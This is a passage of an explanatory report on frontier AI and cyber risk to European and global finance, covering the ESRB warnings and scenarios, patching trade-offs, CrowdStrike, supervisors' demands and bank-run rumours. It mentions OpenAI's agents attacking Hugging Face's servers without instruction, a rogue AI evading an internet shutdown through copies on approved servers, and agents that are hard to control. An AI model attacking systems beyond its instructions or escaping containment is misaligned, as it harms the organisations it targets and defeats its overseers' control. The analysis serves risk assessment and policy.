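Banks would also lose service. Orders between banks often travel over private networks, which might keep working if a measure disrupted only public routes or DNS. But those networks commonly rent capacity on the same cables and pass through the same buildings as public internet traffic, so disconnecting the equipment would stop them too. In either case, customers could not use their banks' apps, and many shops could not take cards.

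The T2 outage of February 2025 delayed wages and pensions even though the internet was working and technicians could move the system to its second site. If the lines were down, the second site would not help, because banks could not reach it either.

Iran made its 2026 shutdowns less disruptive by letting approved services, including financial institutions, keep running. A government trying to isolate an AI would find it harder to make such exceptions, because the AI might have a copy on an approved server, and each exception for a bank would leave the AI another possible path.

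Leaders might also have to decide on a shutdown before they knew who or what was behind an attack, since attribution was one of the main difficulties in RAND's exercise. Suppose officials thought there was a 20 per cent chance that a rogue AI was responsible, and a 25 per cent chance that a shutdown would contain it if so. The shutdown would have a 5 per cent chance of containing a rogue AI, and it would halt much of the country's commerce whether it worked or not. That might be justified to prevent human extinction, but not to prevent a few days of disrupted payments.

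Cutting off only the data centres, cloud accounts or networks that the AI is using would do far less damage. Most banks could continue to operate, and investigators could still use the internet to look for other copies. But operators can do this only if they know where the AI is running. OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, nine days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

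## Financial regulators' warnings and scenarios of 2026

On 7 July 2026, four days before OpenAI's agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) warned that AI models had become a danger to the EU's financial system as a whole. The ESRB brings together central banks and financial supervisors to look for problems that could spread from one institution to many. It can issue warnings and recommendations but not orders. Other authorities issued similar warnings between May and December. They fear that attackers will use AI and that banks will break their own systems while hurrying to keep those attackers out.

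### How a patch helps an attacker

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and waits, often for 90 days, before publishing it, so that the maker can write a fix, called a patch. After publication, attackers used to need days or weeks to write a program that exploited the flaw. Banks used that time to test the patch, since a bad patch, like an attack, can stop payments.

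According to the *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (ESRB, 2026), frontier AI models can now write a program that exploits a software flaw in minutes or hours. A patch makes this easier, because an attacker can have a model compare the old and new versions of the software, and the changed lines show where the flaw was. Every organisation that has not yet installed the patch is then a target. The ESRB's background report, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), describes "unpatchable time windows", in which a bank cannot test and install a patch before someone has used it to develop an attack.

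Suppose attackers need 12 hours after a patch comes out to exploit the flaw it fixes, and a bank needs five days to test the patch. The bank is exposed for four and a half days. It could install the patch untested, but that risks an outage. If one untested patch in 200 causes an outage, a bank that installs ten a month has about a 5 per cent chance of at least one outage that month. If it installs 100, the chance is about 39 per cent.

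The ESRB expects the number of patches to rise because models find flaws faster. Banks now assess each serious flaw separately and repair the most dangerous ones first. If 40 critical patches arrive each week and a team can test only ten, 120 will be waiting after four weeks, which is 12 weeks' work. Leaving minor flaws for later is also less safe than it was, because a model may combine several into a serious attack.

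A bank can reduce the risks of both rushing and delaying a patch by installing it on a few machines first, switching off the vulnerable feature while it tests, or taking a system off the internet. These options work less well for a settlement system, which keeps every bank's balance in one ledger and has to stay open. The euro area's T2 stopped briefly after a software update on 6 July, the day before the ESRB published its warning. Cloudflare faced the same choice between speed and testing in December 2025, when its hurried protection against the React flaw caused an outage.

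There is therefore good evidence that patching can cause outages, but in July the evidence that AI-written attacks will outpace patching was weaker. The ESRB acknowledged that there was little data on how the models performed outside tests, and it relied heavily on developers' reports and the AI Security Institute's simulated network.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The ESRB's example of a failure in shared software is the CrowdStrike incident, which involved no attacker and, as far as anyone has reported, no AI. CrowdStrike is an American security company whose program runs deep inside the Windows operating system to detect intruders. On 19 July 2024, the company sent customers a new file of detection rules. The file made the program look for a 21st value when it had been given only 20, so the program tried to read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed.

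CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Many crashed again at each restart before they could download the corrected file, so someone had to start them in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. If each machine took 15 minutes, repairing all of them would have taken more than two million hours.

Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed appointments, and customers of some banks could not log in or pay by card. Fewer than 1 per cent of the world's Windows computers crashed, but large organisations were far more likely than households to use CrowdStrike. The ESRB cites an estimate that the incident cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion.

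CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages but sent detection rules to everyone at once, so that customers would have them before attackers struck. Cloudflare also sent out its bot-detection file all at once in November 2025, for much the same reason. Both companies have since begun releasing these updates in stages.

The incident is more worrying than the ESRB's dilemma because the banks had not chosen to skip a test. The supplier sent the new rules immediately, even to customers who deliberately ran an older version of the program. A bank can therefore test its own patches carefully and still suffer an outage because a supplier rushed an update.

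### Three hypothetical scenarios

The ESRB's report ends with three scenarios for how such attacks might develop. The ESRB wrote them to help authorities discuss the risks. It does not estimate how likely any of them is or claim that they cover every possibility.

| Hypothetical scenario | Attackers | Targets | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual erosion of trust | Criminal groups, and state-linked hackers who want money | Small and medium-sized banks, other financial firms, crypto companies | Several crypto companies are ruined and authorities wind up one bank, but the wider system keeps working |
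| Strategic intelligence gathering | Highly capable states and their intelligence services | Large EU banks, central banks and supervisors | Services run normally while foreign competitors gain from stolen information |
| Coordinated disruption | A state with second-tier cyber capabilities, later joined by criminals and activists | Payment, clearing and settlement systems, and the most important banks | Key services fail, with severe short- and long-term damage |

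In the crime scenario, the thefts do less harm than the reaction to them. Customers of smaller banks move their deposits to larger ones because they expect their own bank to be next. Rating agencies then downgrade the smaller banks, which makes borrowing more expensive for them and leads to more withdrawals.

The spies in the intelligence scenario take about three months to infiltrate most of the large banks and authorities. The banks notice odd behaviour in their systems but put it down to noise. Central banks see more attacks but remain convinced that none has succeeded. European banks gradually lose business to rivals that seem to know their plans.

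In the coordinated attack scenario, intelligence agencies learn that a hostile state has obtained a frontier model, but wrongly expect the state to attack defence companies, power and water. Instead, it breaks into financial infrastructure and prepares a disinformation campaign. When the state can no longer hide the model, it attacks early and leaks the model so that others can join in. Backup arrangements cannot cope with so many simultaneous failures.

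That last step is the weakest part of the scenario because the ESRB does not say which systems stop, for how long, or why each backup fails. T2's ten-hour outage in 2025 delayed wages and pensions without causing lasting damage, so a severe long-term crisis would presumably require several systems to fail for days, or corrupted records. Either is possible, but the ESRB assumes that such a crisis would follow, when a stress test should investigate whether it would.

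People direct the AI in all three scenarios. None includes agents that attack an organisation without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did later that month in the Hugging Face case. The ESRB had stopped collecting data for the report on 1 June, so it could not have used that case, but an updated version ought to include something like it.

The scenarios also assume that European institutions cannot use comparable models to defend themselves. The ESRB was already concerned about access when it wrote them. It reported that Anthropic had withdrawn access to its latest models, citing American export controls, and that only one leading AI developer has its headquarters in the EU. The ESRB wants all member states to have timely access to such models. Hugging Face analysed the attack it suffered with an openly available model, so a bank without the best models could still defend itself to some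 extent, though it might find fewer of its own flaws.

### What the IMF, the central banks and the FSB asked for

The International Monetary Fund published a blog post titled *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* on 7 May 2026. The Bank of England, the UK Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience the same month.

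The ECB went further, because it can require banks to act. On the day the ESRB published its warning, Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the heads of about 110 large banks. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) says that AI greatly increases the speed and scale of existing risks rather than creating entirely new ones, and that the change is permanent. She gave the banks until 31 October to submit an action plan with resources, deadlines and named responsibilities. The order also covers the European units of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*).

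Buch says banks should list all the software they use, including open-source components, and protect internet-facing systems first. They should patch faster, watch their systems more closely, and check that suppliers can keep up. Over the longer term they should replace obsolete systems, limit how far an intruder can move, and rehearse recovery from fast attacks on many systems at once. They should also assume that someone will get through their outer defences. To free staff for this work, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on computer risks from September to February 2027, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026).

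In the letter, Buch wants procedures that allow rapid patching while keeping systems stable, but sets no limit on how long a critical flaw may stay open or how much extra downtime is acceptable. A single limit might do harm because banks vary so much. But without any limit, a bank that patches recklessly and one that tests too slowly can both claim to be following the letter.

In July, the EU's three supervisory authorities (ESAs) for banks, insurers and markets issued a joint *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026). They repeat the ECB's demand that banks fix weaknesses inspectors have already found, and say that other supervisors may set similar expectations. Fixing these weaknesses may be the most useful request, since an attacker with a good model would probably find them too.

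The Financial Stability Board (FSB) monitors the global financial system for the G20 countries. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers in late August that frontier AI may change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" (FSB, 2026). Seers reported for Reuters that Bailey called AI's effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern for the financial system and said many countries had no arrangements for managing the deployment of advanced models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes his concern that a few suppliers serve much of the industry.

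Bailey asked authorities to support the safe release of models, and financial firms to ensure they and their critical suppliers could recover from an attack, according to the FSB (2026). The request about model release matters because no bank or bank supervisor can control which models attackers obtain. But his letter sets out priorities more than it argues from evidence. It was only two pages long, according to *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026), and also had to cover debt and share prices.

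In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) pointed to more sophisticated agents, better open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and recent incidents that showed how hard agents are to control, both individually and in groups. It concluded that cyber and operational risks had become a more prominent threat to financial stability. Of the statements covered in this section, it comes closest to describing the danger of an AI acting without instructions.

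These warnings are not fully independent. Bailey is also governor of the Bank of England, and the ECB's president chairs the ESRB, as Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* notes. The ESRB cites the ECB's letter, the letter cites the ESRB's warning, and the EU supervisory authorities cite the ESRB and the IMF. The authorities may well be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent authorities would be.

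### Rules for critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to manage computer risks, test their systems and report major incidents. Their contracts with technology suppliers must include terms such as the right to inspect the supplier and a way to leave it. Each firm also keeps a register of those contracts, and EU authorities use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical to the whole industry.

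The authorities published their first list of critical suppliers in November 2025. It names 19 companies, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. The authorities can demand documents from these companies, inspect them and recommend changes. A company that withholds information faces a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. Suppliers can reject recommendations, but as a last resort, national authorities can make financial firms stop using a supplier's services. That threat is hard to carry out, because moving a bank to another cloud host takes months or years, and many banks would have to move at once.

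Neither Cloudflare nor CrowdStrike was on that first list, although faults at both had caused disruption worldwide. The ESRB notes that the registers may miss suppliers further down the chain and the open-source code their products depend on. Volunteers maintain much of this kind of code, so there may be no company for a supervisor to inspect. Some firms are also exempt from keeping a register. Under DORA, a bank remains responsible for services it has outsourced, even when it has little chance of finding out what they depend on.

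Britain has a similar regime, but there the Treasury designates critical suppliers, under a 2023 law. The Bank of England and other regulators can then set rules for the services those suppliers provide to financial firms. Designated suppliers have to map what those services rely on, test how they would cope with a severe disruption, and tell regulators and customers about serious incidents. Regulators can restrict or ban a supplier that fails to comply. The rules took effect in January 2025 but apply to nobody until the Treasury designates a supplier. A year later it had designated none, and a parliamentary committee urged it to start before the end of 2026.

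Both regimes would give supervisors a better view of a shared supplier like Brazil's C&M Software, but would help less in the first hour of an attack. A supervisor's inspection and recommendation take months, and the faulty CrowdStrike file did its damage in 78 minutes.

### After the October deadline

The banks have sent the ECB their plans, according to *Τράπεζες*, a Greek report by newmoney. Buch had promised to discuss each plan with its bank, compare them all, and share her conclusions with the banks. The comparison could show something no single bank can see, such as 40 banks relying on the same company to restore their systems in the same week.

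Joshua Walker (2026) reports in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* that the ECB's latest annual review found deficiencies at 92 per cent of lenders and that nearly three quarters received poor scores. The scores are probably more informative than the 92 per cent figure, because a deficiency may be minor.

The ECB's own incident figures are less alarming. CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* reports that malicious acts made up a fairly small share of major cyber incidents at euro area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026, and that most of those did little harm. About a fifth of incidents began at outside suppliers. Vice-president Boris Vujčić likewise writes in his foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that heavy reliance on a small group of suppliers worsens operational risk.

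These figures are evidence against any claim that AI attacks were already overwhelming banks by September. They are a poor guide to the next two years, because the models that alarmed the ESRB appeared only in spring 2026 and their developers restricted access to them. They would also exclude any spying that nobody had noticed. Newmoney reports that an attack on one Cypriot bank in the third quarter lasted 200 hours and became public only later, but it does not link the attack to AI.

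The ECB sees outsourcing as partly a protection. Large suppliers, such as cloud companies, often have early access to the best AI models and staff who know how to use them, so a small bank may be safer on their systems than on its own. But outsourcing also makes more banks depend on the same few suppliers, most of them based outside the EU, which makes the banks more likely to fail at the same time.

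In late November the ESRB's board named cyber risk the greatest systemic threat to the EU's financial system, according to debater.gr's *ESRB*. The board, which published its conclusions on 3 December, also mentioned serious thefts by hackers inside and outside the EU, but found that the financial system had held up well so far. Newmoney's *ESRB* reports the board's concern that faster patching leads to frequent interruptions of service, which had been a prediction in July. Also on 3 December, Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reported calls for authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies. Banks can only install patches that their suppliers have written, so pressure on the banks alone would not remove all of the delay.

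The Bank of England will include frontier AI in its 2027 test of how financial firms handle disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank is also preparing an exercise in which authorities coordinate their response to several simultaneous cyber incidents. This exercise would begin to test the assumption behind the ESRB's most severe scenario.

The ECB is preparing a letter that will ask banks to move sooner to encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers, according to myportal.gr's *ΕΚΤ*, which relays the *Financial Times*. Concern about encryption grew after Anthropic said its AI systems had found an algorithm relevant to the mathematics behind two of the new encryption standards. Anthropic called the result theoretical, and American agencies said there was no immediate, widespread threat. If someone broke the encryption that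 banks use, forged payment orders and altered web pages could pass checks that now stop them. A survey of 85 EU banks found that only 8 per cent had a working plan for the upgrade.

### Rumours and bank runs

An attack that takes no money can still harm a bank if it prompts depositors to withdraw, because a bank cannot repay them all at once. The run on Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender to technology companies, showed in March 2023 how fast depositors can leave. On 8 March the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, when regulators closed the bank. The two sums equalled more than four fifths of its deposits at the end of 2022.

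Many of the customers were start-ups that shared investors, read the same messages and could move money from their phones. But they also had good reason to leave, because the losses were real and more than 90 per cent of the deposits were uninsured. Cookson and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, found that American banks with more exposure on Twitter lost more of their market value during the run, even after allowing for their losses and uninsured deposits. Social media seems to have worsened a weak bank's problems rather than brought down a sound bank.

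False rumours can still affect how bank customers behave. In May 2019, WhatsApp messages claimed that Britain's Metro Bank was about to fail, and customers queued to empty their safe deposit boxes. The rumour was false and the bank survived, but the claim was not absurd, because the bank had disclosed a serious accounting error that January and was trying to raise capital.

Most evidence on AI-made rumours comes from what people say they would do. In a British study published in 2025 by two disinformation research firms, about 60 per cent of bank customers who saw AI-generated false stories about their bank said they were at least somewhat likely to move their money. The researchers estimated that £10 of advertising could shift up to £1 million in deposits. That is hard to believe as a forecast, because survey respondents do not have to open another account and the bank had no chance to reply.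 Criminals would also have tried it widely by now if it were anywhere near that cheap.

A rumour would be more dangerous during an outage. If a convincing rumour spreads that hackers have erased a bank's accounts while its app is down, customers cannot check their balances, and the bank may be unable to email them. Deposit insurance should keep most households calm, because it protects up to €100,000 per person at each bank in the EU. Companies with larger balances have more reason to withdraw their money. The central bank can lend to a bank that is losing deposits, but only if the settlement system is working.

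The ECB wants banks to tell customers to keep "sufficient cash" in case of an attack, according to CNA. If each of the euro area's roughly 350 million people withdrew €100, the total would be €35 billion, about 2% of the roughly €1.6 trillion of euro banknotes in circulation. The advice is sensible if people follow it before an outage, but if they first hear it during one, it could help start the queues for cash it was meant to prevent.

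Some people may eventually let software decide when to move their money. In an ECB simulation, some agents trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) produced run-like behaviour, while agents based on language models were less coordinated. This is mildly reassuring about savers who might let a chatbot manage their accounts, but the result depends on the simulation's rules. If millions of real savers used the same model with similar instructions, they might act together more than the simulated agents did.

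### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several large American systems failed within days of one another. The Federal Aviation Administration halted departures nationwide for longer than at any time since the September 2001 attacks. Microsoft's Outlook email stopped working for many users. On Monday 16 November, some JPMorgan Chase customers could not access their accounts, and United Airlines briefly delayed departures.

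Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing to the incidents. Others online blamed rogue agents. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Josephine Walker, 2026) reports that experts saw no sign of hacking and little that the incidents had in common. Chase blamed an internal software bug that delayed transactions involving other banks. Microsoft cited a months-old bug combined with heavier traffic and reduced capacity, and the FAA said that a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment. United cited only a technology problem.

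Downdetector received almost six million American complaints in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. Yet it counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, fewer than the usual five. If major outages happened independently at the usual rate, about one week in nine would have three or more by chance. A bad week was therefore not surprising, though that week's failures reached an unusually large number of people.

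The outages do not support the ESRB's fear of AI-assisted attacks on shared systems. It is less clear whether they support its fear of hurried patching. Axios reports that most were attributed to software patching, and that institutions are rushing to repair old code before AI-equipped attackers can exploit it. But Walker's explanations for the Chase, Microsoft and FAA outages do not mention a security patch. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb told Axios that the outages were ordinary cascading failures and had nothing to do with AI-written code. She compares them to a broken traffic light that gridlocks the surrounding streets, a description that also fits Amazon's October 2025 outage fairly well.

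David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, thinks companies are cutting the tests and cross-checks that used to catch mistakes. He may be right even if AI wrote none of the faulty code, since overloaded reviewers also miss errors in code written by people.

Politicians and engineers still explain outages according to what they already believe, but supervisors could settle part of the question with data. EU banks already report major incidents under DORA, and they could also state in each report whether the fault followed an emergency patch and whether an AI tool wrote or recommended the change. After a year, the authorities could compare outage rates for hurried and fully tested patches.

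*Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Milliken and Seers) reports that the Bank concluded from recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses that financial firms should avoid relying on a single provider of critical software. That advice applies whether the next fault is caused by an attacker, an AI agent or an old bug.

### Why the ESRB expects defenders to gain

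The ESRB thinks attackers will lose their advantage. In its report, it says the models' defensive uses will probably outweigh their offensive ones in the long run, as happened with earlier technologies. In its warning, it expects the benefits to arrive gradually over the next few years, with higher risk in the meantime.

The ESRB offers little evidence for this beyond the historical comparison, but a reasonable argument supports it. A software maker can have a model search its code before release, whereas an attacker usually has to wait until after release. Once the maker fixes a flaw and customers install the patch, no attacker can exploit that flaw against them.

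How much defenders gain depends on how fast new flaws appear. A hypothetical bank has software with 1,000 flaws that a model could find. Each year the bank removes half of its flaws, and new code adds 100. The total falls to 600 after one year and 300 after three, and eventually settles at 200. If AI tools lead programmers to write much more code, adding 200 flaws a year instead, the total settles at 400. Defenders are better off in both cases, but an attacker needs only one remaining flaw.

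Some banks will also benefit much later than others. A large bank can pay for the best models and for people to act on the results. A small bank has many of the same fixed costs but far less income, and may depend on a supplier that patches slowly or on a system too old to change safely. The ESRB warns that the weakest institution may affect the stability of the rest. If small banks catch up several years after large ones, attackers will have those years to concentrate on the small banks, much as criminals do in the ESRB's mildest scenario.
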